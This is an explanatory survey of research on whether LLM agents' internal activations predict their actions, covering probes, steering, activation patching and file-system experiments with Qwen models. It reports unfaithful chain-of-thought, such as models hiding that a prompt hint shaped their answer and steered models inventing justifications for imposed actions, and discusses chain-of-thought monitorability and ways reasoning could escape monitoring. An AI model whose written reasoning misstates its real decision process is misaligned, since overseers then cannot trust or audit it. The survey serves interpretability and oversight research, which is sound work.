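# Do the internal states of LLM agents predict their actions?

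## How a language-model agent acts and what can be read inside it

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts repeatedly in an environment (a website, a file system, a game) and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Companies and researchers use such agents for web navigation, programming and scientific work. A supervisor who wants to know what an agent is about to do can examine its actions so far, the text the model writes before it acts, and the numbers inside the network while it runs. Researchers disagree about how much either the text or the numbers show about the next action, partly because they use the same words ("encodes", "predicts", "decides") for different findings.

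### One step of a shopping agent

For example, an agent might be told to buy a blue kettle that holds at least 1.5 litres and costs under $40. It searches a shopping site, which returns two products. Kettle A is blue, holds 1.7 litres and costs $38. Kettle B is blue and costs $29, but its listing gives no capacity. This results page is the *observation*. The model then produces *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, such as "Both kettles are blue and under $40, and B is cheaper, so I'll open B." Its *action* is to click on B. The site then returns a new observation, B's product page, which gives the capacity as 1.2 litres. One round of observation, reasoning and action is a *step*, and the sequence of steps in one attempt at a task is a *trajectory*. The agent can still succeed in this trajectory by going back and buying A.

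*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the format by adding written thoughts to the actions an agent can take. A thought changes only the text that the model reads next, not the website. On a household text game, Google's PaLM-540B with thoughts had a success rate 34 percentage points higher than earlier agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. On a simulated shop, the difference was 10 points. The gain over the same model without thoughts could be small. On one set of factual questions, the model answered 27.4 per cent correctly with thoughts and 25.7 per cent without. These figures are for a 2022 model, and they give little evidence of how much current agents depend on what they write.

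Some notation helps. Write oₜ for the observation at step t, rₜ for the reasoning and aₜ for the action. The history sₜ is everything the model has in front of it when step t begins: the instruction, the earlier steps and the newest observation oₜ. The *policy* π(a | sₜ) is the probability that the model gives to each available action a. An agent that reasons first picks its action from π(a | sₜ, rₜ), so its policy at the start of the step is an average over everything it might write:

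π(a | sₜ) = Σᵣ p(r | sₜ) · π(a | sₜ, r)

Suppose the agent clicks B in 95 of 100 reruns from the same page. The equation allows two explanations. Almost any reasoning might have led to a click on B, or the model might nearly always write reasoning that favours B, with the click depending on that reasoning. Much of the dispute over written reasoning is about how to tell these two cases apart.

### What an observer can read

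The site's log records the agent's actions. Anyone with the transcript can read the written reasoning, but only someone with the model's weights can read the *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally.

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its own output to a running total, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared channel that the model's components read from and write to:

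hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (output of attention) + (output of the feed-forward block)

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms the vector in place. The running total at layer ℓ and a chosen token is the *hidden state* hₗ(sₜ), or h for short. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) used a 40-layer model in which h is a list of 2,048 numbers. The study recomputed these numbers after the agent had run by replaying the saved text through the model, which works if one has both the weights and the exact tokens.

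*OLIVIA* (2026) describes how the model multiplies its last-layer hidden state h by a fixed vector for each possible next token. When the choice is restricted to the valid actions, each action gets a score that is linear in h, and these scores become the probabilities that make up the policy. It is therefore unsurprising that one can read the next action from the last layer at the last token before the action, since that hidden state is nearly the output itself. Predicting the action from earlier layers or earlier tokens is more interesting, especially from tokens that come before any reasoning.

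Written reasoning describes how a model reached its output, and that description can be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that people tend to confuse: whether an explanation is *plausible*, meaning it convinces a human reader, and whether it is *faithful*, meaning it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. They also argue for judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models and inputs, because an explanation simplifies the computation and some input will always expose a mismatch.

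*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the faithfulness of a chain of thought into four requirements. The steps must be causally relevant, so that altering one can alter the conclusion. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning, which rules out justifications made up afterwards. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing every important cause, and it should be sound, meaning logically correct. Soundness is an odd requirement, since a model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately has been faithful, as the paper partly concedes.

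Suppose the kettle agent opens whichever product comes last on the page. Its sentence about price may still be plausible, but if the two prices were swapped, it would click the last product anyway, after writing a different sentence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful when that influence bypasses the text. Barez and colleagues review an experiment that found such shortcuts. Researchers put an answer in the prompt, and models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Tests of this kind may overstate the problem.

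### Probes and how to score them

A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read some property from h while the model itself stays fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the standard review of the method. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The probe gives a probability of 0.5 when w·h + b is 0, and about 0.88 when it is 2. To build a probe for the kettle agent, one would collect a few thousand pages with two products, save h at the last token before the reasoning starts, and label each case by whether the agent went on to click the first product. One would then fit w and b on most of the cases and test the probe on the rest. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this for the choice of whether to call a software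 tool. They fitted a separate probe for each combination of layer and token position they sampled, to see where in the text the choice becomes readable.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose the agent clicked the first product on three pages (the positive cases), which the probe scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the second product on three others (the negative cases), which it scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine pairs of one positive and one negative, the probe orders all but one correctly (0.4 against 0.6), so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all six would not change it, and even a high AUROC does not show where to set the threshold for an alarm.

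*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, studies a web agent that sometimes tries to use page elements that do not exist. A probe could predict these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 before the agent produced any output. Given one step that was about to go wrong and one that was not, the probe would tell which was which four times in five.

A probe's score can also be misleadingly high, because a classifier with enough free weights will find some pattern in nearly anything. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend in their survey that researchers also train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does almost as well on those, the original score reflects the probe's ability to fit labels more than it reflects what is in the model.

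### Changing the state

A probe only watches. To find out whether h matters for the action, one has to change it.

*Steering* adds a vector to the hidden state during a run: h′ = h + αv. The vector v is usually the difference between two class means. For the kettle agent, it would be the difference between the average h over pages where the agent clicked the first product and the average h over pages where it clicked the second. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. Large pushes can disturb a model in many ways, so steering experiments need a control. Esakkiraja and colleagues repeated their steering with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it changed none of the model's decisions about tools.

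In steering, the added vector may change several things at once, and a direction found in one setting may fail in another. Aghzal and colleagues used their probe's weights as v and cut the web agent's invented elements by as much as 85 per cent, but also turned 7 per cent of valid actions into invented ones. When they changed the list of available actions from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list, the probe got substantially worse and the steering lost much of its effect, even though the task was the same.

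*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on two versions of the kettle page that differ only in the price of A, $38 in one and $48 in the other. The researcher then reruns the $38 page, but replaces h at the price tokens in one layer with the values from the $48 run. If the probability of clicking A drops, those activations carry price information that the model uses, and the size of the drop measures their effect.

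This needs two runs that differ in only one detail, and agents rarely produce such pairs. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create them by deleting the agent's chosen action from the list of actions on the page. Only 38 per cent of the deletions produced the error they wanted to study. In the rest, the agent picked a different valid action, and after one step the two runs were on pages too different to compare.

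### Three claims that need different evidence

One claim is that the next action is *decodable* from the state, meaning that a probe can recover the action from it. A good score on held-out cases is enough to show this.

A further claim is that the state predicts the action better than the visible text does. Strictly, h contains nothing that is not already in the text, because the model computes h from the text and its weights. The claim means that the model has already done some work that an outside reader would have to repeat. To support it, a researcher has to compare the probe with a predictor that sees the same text up to the same token. Once the kettle agent has written that it will open B, a probe that predicts a click on B adds nothing to the text. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) compares hidden states just before an action with surface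 text and observable metadata, and describes its claims as predictive, not causal. Even crude baselines are worth including. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* compares its probes with a baseline that uses only the length of the trajectory so far.

Every output passes through h, so h as a whole trivially causes the action. The claim worth testing is that the particular direction found by the probe causes it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness and found that the internal features most closely aligned with the probe's weights need not be the ones the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. A probe reads the count accurately from some final-layer activations, although patching them changes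 nothing, and recovers little from some middle-layer activations that flip the answer when patched. If removing some information doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still be using that information from a second copy.

### Four things a probe can predict

Studies also differ in what they train the probe to predict. The target may be the agent's *next action*, which on the kettle page is a click on B; the *best action*, which is a click on A; a *fact about the environment*, such as that A costs less than $40; or *eventual success*, which is not yet determined.

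Labelling an agent's best action is harder than labelling its next action, which can be read from a record of what it did. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses WebShop, a simulated shop where an agent searches and clicks for up to 15 steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase fits the instruction. The *action value* of a click is how good the outcome is expected to be if the agent makes that click now. The paper estimates this value by letting the model continue 40 times from each candidate product. The value depends on the agent as well as the product, so clicking on a kettle that fits the instruction perfectly has a low value if the agent often fails to complete the purchase.

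Probes for facts about the environment build on work that decoded board states from models trained on the game Othello. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) applies this approach to planning problems, with probes for whether an action is valid and which facts will hold after it. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) fits a probe at every step of a trajectory to predict whether the run will eventually succeed. Such a probe may learn only to recognise hard tasks, not to detect how the current run is going. Keeping all runs of one task on the same side of the split between training and test data stops the probe from memorising tasks, but it can still learn features that hard tasks share.

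A competent agent usually takes the best action, so a probe trained to predict either the agent's next action or the best action will score well on both. The two differ only when the agent errs, which is when a supervisor most needs to know which one the probe has learned. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore fits two probes to the same hidden states, one for whether the model needs a tool and the other for whether it calls one.

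### Three views

One view is that the hidden state already fixes the action when the model begins to write, so the written reasoning mostly justifies it. Esakkiraja and colleagues argue this for the choice to call a tool. Another view is that the written reasoning produces the action, at least when the model could not do the task without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) takes this condition from earlier studies. Luo and colleagues argue for a third view, that agents can have information about which action is better and still take the worse one.

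## The view that the action is settled before the reasoning is written

On this view, the kettle agent clicks B in nearly every rerun because its hidden state already makes B the likely choice when it starts to write. If so, a probe should be able to predict the action from the hidden state before the reasoning starts. Changing the state at that point should also change the action, and the model should then write reasoning that supports the new action. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested these predictions on the choice of whether to call a tool.

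### Reading the choice in advance

The experiments used two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with about 4 and 9 billion parameters. Each model received a user's request and a list of tools, wrote its reasoning, and then either called a tool or replied in words. One set of requests came from When2Call, an NVIDIA benchmark with 3,652 multiple-choice examples. The correct response is to call a tool in about 57 per cent of them, and in the rest it is to answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that the tools cannot help. The other set came from BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and mixed simple requests that an available tool can satisfy with requests that no available tool fits.

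The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state just before the first token of reasoning, and its label is what the model went on to do, whether or not that was correct. AUROC exceeded 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and 0.95 in three of the four combinations.

Probes fitted about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning predict the action clearly less well than probes fitted at the last token before it. Later probes improve until the prediction is almost perfect at the last token of reasoning. The authors suggest that the model becomes less certain as it starts to check itself. The drop could instead arise because the last token before the reasoning plays the same role in every example, while the token 5 per cent of the way in can be any word, which makes the action harder to predict with a linear probe.

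The earliest and final probes agree in over 80 per cent of cases. Unrelated predictions would agree about half the time, so this is a strong link. In the remaining cases, fewer than one in five, the choice the probes detect changes while the model writes.

### Pushing the choice

To test whether the early state affects the action, the authors steered the models with the difference between the average hidden state before tool calls and the average before replies without a tool. They steered towards a call on 100 held-out examples where the unsteered model had not made one, and away from a call on 100 where it had. The table gives the percentage of examples where the action flipped at strengths of α = 4, 8 and 12. For GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations are much larger, the strengths were 10, 20 and 30.

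| Model and benchmark | Push | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | towards a call | 16 | 38 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | away from a call | 10 | 26 | 49 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | towards a call | 11 | 32 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | away from a call | 6 | 12 | 26 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | towards a call | 3 | 13 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | away from a call | 10 | 9 | 11 |
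| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | towards a call | 29 | 52 | 79 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | away from a call | 9 | 27 | 58 |

(The paper's breakdown by outcome lists 45 flips, but this table lists 49.) Stronger pushes flipped more choices in every row but one, and pushes along the unrelated true-or-false direction flipped none, so the effect does not come merely from disturbing the model.

Steering seems to work best when the model's decision was already close. In all eight rows, the unsteered model had written more, on average, on the examples that flipped than on those that did not. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the examples that flipped towards a tool call had 420 tokens of unsteered reasoning, against 158 for the rest. The difference is negligible in one row, where GLM-Z1-9B was steered towards a call on BFCL.

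Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) report a cleaner intervention in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* They switched off reasoning in Qwen3-8B and wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". They kept the pairs in which the "write" type of request led to a tool call and the "discuss" type did not, then computed the average difference between the two types' hidden states at the last token of the prompt. Adding this vector at that one token produced a tool call on every held-out "discuss" request, and subtracting it prevented the call on every "write" request.

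They then used the same vector on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of long exchanges in which the agent has 16 to 43 tools and a history of earlier calls. Adding the vector turned 70 per cent of text replies into tool calls, and subtracting it stopped 36.7 per cent of calls. A random vector of the same length changed 0 and 1.5 per cent, respectively. This is good evidence that the state at the last token of the prompt controls the choice in a working agent, at least when the agent writes no reasoning. But with reasoning off, the model produces its first output token directly from that state, and a tool call in Qwen3 starts with a special marker token. The experiment doesn't show whether the early state would still control the choice after several hundred tokens of reasoning.

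### Reasoning that fits an imposed action

Some evidence for the view comes from the reasoning a model writes when it is steered. In one example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asks the model to play "baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the playback volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B notes that it can't play music and tells the user so. The probe gives a tool call a probability of 0.16. When steered toward a tool call with α = 12, the model still notes that the tool only changes the volume. It then reasons that the user may want the song played and that this is the available function, so the correct action is to set the volume to 100, and it makes that call.

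To see how common this is, the authors gave pairs of unsteered and steered responses to two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each judge had to assign the change to one of six categories:

- *seamless divergence*: the steered response argues fluently for a different action;
- *confabulated support*: it invents facts, parameter values or wishes of the user;
- *constraint override*: it mentions an obstacle and dismisses it on weak grounds;
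- *inflated deliberation*: it hedges and re-evaluates much more;
- *decision instability*: it argues for one action and then shifts to another;
- *no meaningful difference*.

The judges chose the same category for 62 to 93 of the 100 pairs, depending on the setting. Across both models and benchmarks, they agreed on 161 cases in which the push had produced a tool call, classing 108 as confabulated support and 48 as constraint override. So in nearly all of these cases, the model wrote a bad argument for the action the researchers had imposed.

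That figure is impressive partly because of how the test was designed. The researchers pushed the model towards a tool call only in examples where it had declined to make one, and in most of these either no tool fits or the user has left out some detail. Reasoning that ends in a tool call in such cases can hardly avoid inventing something or ignoring an obstacle. The judges also knew which way the researchers had pushed the model.

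The pattern is different when steering pushes the model away from a tool call. Of the 88 flips on which the judges agreed, they classed 32 as decision instability, 29 as inflated deliberation, 23 as seamless divergence and only 4 as confabulated support. In one example, a user asks for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, and the probe gives a tool call a probability of 0.9992. The steered model questions whether the tool needs a state as well as a city, writes nearly three times as much as it did without steering, and finally asks the user for more detail. Its reasoning reads like doubt that leads to a different choice rather than a defence of a choice already made, as one would expect if the steering worked partly through the text.

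Another example fits the view better. A user asks for the weather in Quintana Roo, and the steered model repeatedly reconsiders whether the tool accepts Mexican states. It writes 3.6 times as much as the unsteered model and then makes the same call.

### Answers that are readable before the explanation

Similar findings exist for models that only answer questions. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, that follow instructions but have no special training to reason. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, after a prompt ending in "Let's think step by step:". The authors recorded the hidden state at that final colon.

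Their probe is the difference between two class means, w = μ(yes) − μ(no), so it needs no regression. The questions are grouped by the answer the model went on to give. A new question's score is the cosine similarity between its hidden state and w. The authors randomised which answer carried the letter A, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. They also tested whether the models needed their reasoning by replacing it with either an ellipsis or a slightly altered version that implied the wrong answer. The table shows the range over the five models.

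| Task | Probe AUROC | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe is weakest on logical deduction, the task on which written reasoning improves accuracy most. On the anachronism questions it is almost perfect, and removing the reasoning rarely changes the answer. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models often have their answer before they explain it. But on the same questions, falsified reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers. Cox and colleagues accept that the early answer can be revised, which is a much weaker claim than that it is settled. The results for Gemma 2 9B on the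 sports sentences are harder to reconcile with their conclusion. The probe predicts the model's answer with an AUROC of 0.956, but the model gave a different answer 52 per cent of the time when its reasoning was removed.

Steering along w changed answers more often than steering in a random perpendicular direction of the same length, for every model and task. Random steering also had a sizeable effect, with the share of changed answers often levelling off near 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. When Qwen or Gemma flipped to a wrong answer, another model judged whether the premises in the steered model's reasoning were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. In one case, the steered model supported its answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

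Cox and colleagues give more weight to the cases where the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow, because there the answer seems to have changed without going through the written reasoning. They concede that their intervention was still active when the model wrote its final answer, so it may have biased only those last tokens. Many of the flipped responses were also incoherent. The judge classified a random sample of 200 twice, and on the first pass it found both false premises and a faulty conclusion in 108.

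In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They tracked each model's answer to multiple-choice questions over the course of its reasoning in three ways. They trained a probe on the hidden states of all the text so far, cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text had yet indicated an answer.

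On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the model that read only the text lagged well behind. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what people meant by "New World Order", the probe's confidence in one option was above 90 per cent from the first step. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. The authors call such text *performative*. Goodfire, the company behind the research, adds in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the word does not imply deception.

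On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probe's and the text reader's rates of improvement over the reasoning was 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 0.417 on MMLU-Redux. A gap of zero means that they improve at the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the gap was 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU-Redux, so some of that model's reasoning on hard questions still lags behind its internal state.

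Boppana and colleagues also tested whether the excess text was necessary. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence and took the probe's answer. According to Goodfire, this cut token use by 68 per cent on MMLU-Redux while keeping 97 per cent of the original accuracy, and by 33 per cent on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy.

Some of the text seems to reflect real uncertainty. When the probe's confidence was high throughout, DeepSeek-R1 wrote less than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step than at other times. But these passages did not reliably coincide with jumps in the probe's confidence. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar mismatch across nine models and seven benchmarks, where a measure of internal commitment and the answer's appearance in the text coincided on 61.9 per cent of steps.

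### A tendency or a decision

The probes might be picking up what any careful reader could infer from the prompt. Neither Esakkiraja and colleagues nor Cox and colleagues compare their probe with a classifier that sees only the prompt text. This matters for the tool experiments because some When2Call prompts list no tools, and the BFCL requests come from two sources that differ in whether a suitable tool exists, so a classifier given only the text might do very well on both datasets. The text reader that Boppana and colleagues used does not fill this gap, because they let it reply that the reasoning had not yet indicated an answer so that it would not solve the question itself.

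Mendi and Bent (2026) did run this comparison in *Why2Speak*, but for a different choice. Their assistant follows a conversation between several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. With reasoning switched on in Qwen3-8B, a probe on the state before the reasoning reached an AUROC of 0.664, and a text-only classifier reached 0.631. Given the uncertainty in both figures, the early state added little to what the text already revealed, and the choice could be read from the state only later. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to decide at once, without reasoning, the probe reached 0.997 at the same point and the text classifier reached 0.621. The comparison can therefore reveal an early decision when there is one. The study covers only one model and synthetic conversations, but anyone who repeats the tool experiments should include the same comparison.

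Even if a probe predicted the action better than the text did, that would not show that the reasoning has no effect on the action. A person who is good at long division gets the same quotient every time, and anyone can predict it from the question, but the person still gets it by working through the steps on paper. Similarly, an early state may predict a tool call because it predicts the reasoning that leads to the call. The probe may also be detecting something related to the action, such as a word the model is about to write or whether the task needs a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) could predict from the internal states of six models whether a task needed a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96, although the models often called tools they did not need.

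The steering results don't settle whether the action is decided before the reasoning, because Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model throughout the run, while it read the prompt, wrote its reasoning and chose its action. Only the steering vector itself came from the state before the reasoning. Their comparison of runs with and without reasoning suggests that part of the effect depends on the reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the strongest push towards a call flipped 29 per cent of Qwen3-4B's choices on When2Call, against 62 per cent with reasoning on. On BFCL the figures were 27 and 53 per cent. If the written reasoning had no influence on the choice, removing it should not roughly halve the effect. A better experiment would add the vector only at the last prompt token, as Gong and colleagues did, and then let the model reason without further steering.

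At full strength, the push also failed to change the model's choice on more than half of the examples in four of the eight rows of the first table. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that some early decisions are too strong to change. That may be so, but they also count successful flips as evidence for early decisions, and it is hard to see what result would have counted as evidence against them. We would expect the same failures if the model consulted the list of tools again while reasoning and acted on what it found there.

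It is unclear how far these findings extend to larger reasoning models. When Cox and colleagues tested GPT-OSS 20B, which is trained to reason, probes performed much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect even on that task. Esakkiraja and colleagues could read the tool choice early in the same model, though the early and final readings agreed less often than in their two main models. They did not try to steer it, because its architecture needs a different technique. Deciding whether to call a tool may be easy for these models, like the recall questions on which DeepSeek-R1's answer was readable from the start.

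The question is also narrow. Whether to call a tool is a single yes-or-no choice, and each request that Esakkiraja and colleagues used stands alone. The kettle agent has to decide what to search for, which product to open and when to go back, and each decision depends on pages it has not seen when the task begins. Gong and colleagues studied long interactions, but they predicted and changed only whether the agent would call a tool, not which tool or with what arguments.

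## The view that the written reasoning produces the action

Deciding whether to call a tool may be simple enough for a model to do while it reads the request. Other choices depend on a chain of intermediate results, and the structure of the network suggests that the model must work out some of those results in its written reasoning.

Inside the network, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. In a 40-layer model, a result that first appears at layer 30 can affect only the ten layers above it. To use that result in a longer calculation, the model has to write it as a token, which enters at the bottom layer. If each layer counts as one operation, a model with L layers can perform at most L operations in sequence before it acts, or about (n + 1)L if it writes n tokens first.

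Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must pass through the text at some point. On such tasks, the text is the model's working memory. They add that people can normally understand this text, because models learn to use language from human writing. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose quantifying this necessity with a measure they call opaque serial depth.

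Korbak and colleagues name most of the gaps in this argument. Even on a hard task, some of the relevant reasoning can stay in the hidden states. A model could come to use words with private meanings. Researchers are also developing architectures that reason in hidden states without writing anything. And a model may write out reasoning it doesn't need. Korbak and colleagues call this a *propensity* to think out loud, as opposed to a *necessity*. The kettle agent, for example, probably doesn't need text to compare two prices. We therefore can't tell from the architecture alone whether a particular action depends on the reasoning before it.

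### Files with changing locks

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests this dependence in a small file system with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. It gives one command per step, for up to eight steps. The first observation shows which of the four files are locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches the lock on a random file and announces which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. If beta.log started unlocked and the job has switched its lock once, the agent has to work out that it is now locked or use a step to check.

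The conditions differ in whether the agent reasons before each command and how much of its earlier text stays in the prompt. All observations and commands stay in the prompt in every condition, so the agent always has the evidence it needs. The table gives the percentage of move and delete attempts that targeted a locked file, over 500 trajectories per condition for Qwen3-8B and 300 for Qwen3.5-9B.

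| Reasoning before each command | Earlier text kept | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | commands only | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| Yes | commands only | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Yes | commands and short replies | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Yes | commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4 | 3.4 |

Generating reasoning lowers Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points (22.8 − 1.9). Keeping that reasoning for later steps lowers it by another 0.5 points (1.9 − 1.4), which could be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the reductions are 10.4 and 1.4 points, though the effect of keeping the reasoning could be larger. The agents that reason don't avoid violations by doing less. Qwen3-8B archived 1.43 log files per trajectory when it reasoned and kept only its commands, compared with 0.82 without reasoning.

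Reasoning also helped every size of Qwen3 tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the reduction was 20.5 points at 8 billion and only 11.5 at 14 billion, so stronger models may depend less on the written reasoning for a task this small.

These results support the necessity argument less well than they first appear to. A trajectory contains only three toggles, and the architecture doesn't prevent a model from tracking that many in one pass. Most of the errors didn't involve toggles. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule 112 times on log files, and in 106 of those cases the last value written in the prompt was "locked" and no job had toggled the file since. The agent only had to act on that value. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that reasoning both updates the state and connects it to the commands the task allows. In this experiment, the second role seems to account for most of the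 benefit. The experiment shows that these agents rely on their reasoning, but not that they would be unable to do the task without it.

### Notes that go out of date

Earlier reasoning helps an agent more when the agent no longer reasons before acting. Mouseli and Moayedi had each model give the next command without reasoning first, at 400 saved decisions. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 5.25 per cent of decisions when the prompt contained only its earlier commands, and in 1.25 per cent when it contained all its earlier text. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 9.75 to 1.25 per cent, partly because the agent became more cautious. It made 24 permitted moves of log files with its earlier text, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh without that text. Keeping the earlier text also lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent in longer trajectories of sixteen steps, even though the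 agent reasoned at every step.

An old note can't reflect a later event, however. One test used 75 cases per model in which an earlier reply correctly said that a file was unlocked. It compared two versions of the next observation, one that announced a toggle of that file and one that didn't. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B barely reacted to the toggle. It moved the file in 36 cases when nothing had changed and in 31 when the toggle had locked it. With its notes removed, it moved the locked file in only 10 cases, so the outdated notes made this error more common.

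With new reasoning and the note still in place, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 52 cases before the toggle and 21 after it. For Qwen3.5-9B, the number of moves fell from 40 to 1, often because the model checked the file first.

In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors, the job had toggled the same file at least once before, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the file was unlocked. In eleven of them, the model wrote that the toggle had happened "again" but still reached the wrong answer. In a rerun, announcements were labelled with their positions, such as "Event after command 4", without revealing any lock value. The labels cut the unsafe moves from 26 to 13 but had no clear effect on the agent that didn't reason. If the reasoning were only a justification, it is hard to see why clearer evidence would improve the action only when the model reasons about it.

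### What the text has to contain

The benefit might come from the extra computation that more tokens allow, regardless of their content. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and varied only the text placed before the command. The table shows how many of the attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
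|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the reasoning has tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another trajectory | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

Writing dots in place of reasoning doesn't help the model. The dots give it more positions at which to compute, but they carry no results back to the first layer, so we would expect this if the necessity argument is right. Another possible explanation is that these models never learned to use dots.

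The failure of the table of locks is more surprising. Both models could read it and answered questions about the locks almost perfectly, yet they often moved a file that the table listed as locked. The table also made the models less cautious. Qwen3-8B used the command that checks a lock 18 times, down from 155, and the command that moves a file 148 times, up from 79. Its violations rose from 21 to 32, although the rate per attempt fell. The written reasoning therefore contributes something beyond a correct list of facts.

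### A swap, worked through

The most direct test is to give the model reasoning that belongs to a different history. Suppose two copies of a saved prompt differ in one word: copy A begins with "beta.log: unlocked" and copy B with "beta.log: locked". Later in both copies, the background job toggles the file's lock once, and nothing else mentions the lock. The file is therefore now locked in A and unlocked in B, so moving it breaks the rule in A and helps with the task in B.

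The model first reasons about each copy separately. If it reasons correctly about A, it will write that the file started unlocked, that one toggle locked it, and that the model should leave it alone. For B, it will write that the file is now unlocked and that the model should move it. The researchers then paste the reasoning for B into copy A and ask only for the command. The model should leave the file alone if its action comes from the history, but move it if its action comes from the pasted reasoning, even though its own prompt shows that the file is locked.

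Mouseli and Moayedi did this with 122 such pairs for Qwen3-8B. The table gives the number of pairs in which it moved the file.

| Reasoning supplied | Copy A (locked now) | Copy B (unlocked now) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 |
| Reasoning written for A | 4 | 4 |
| Reasoning written for B | 39 | 37 |

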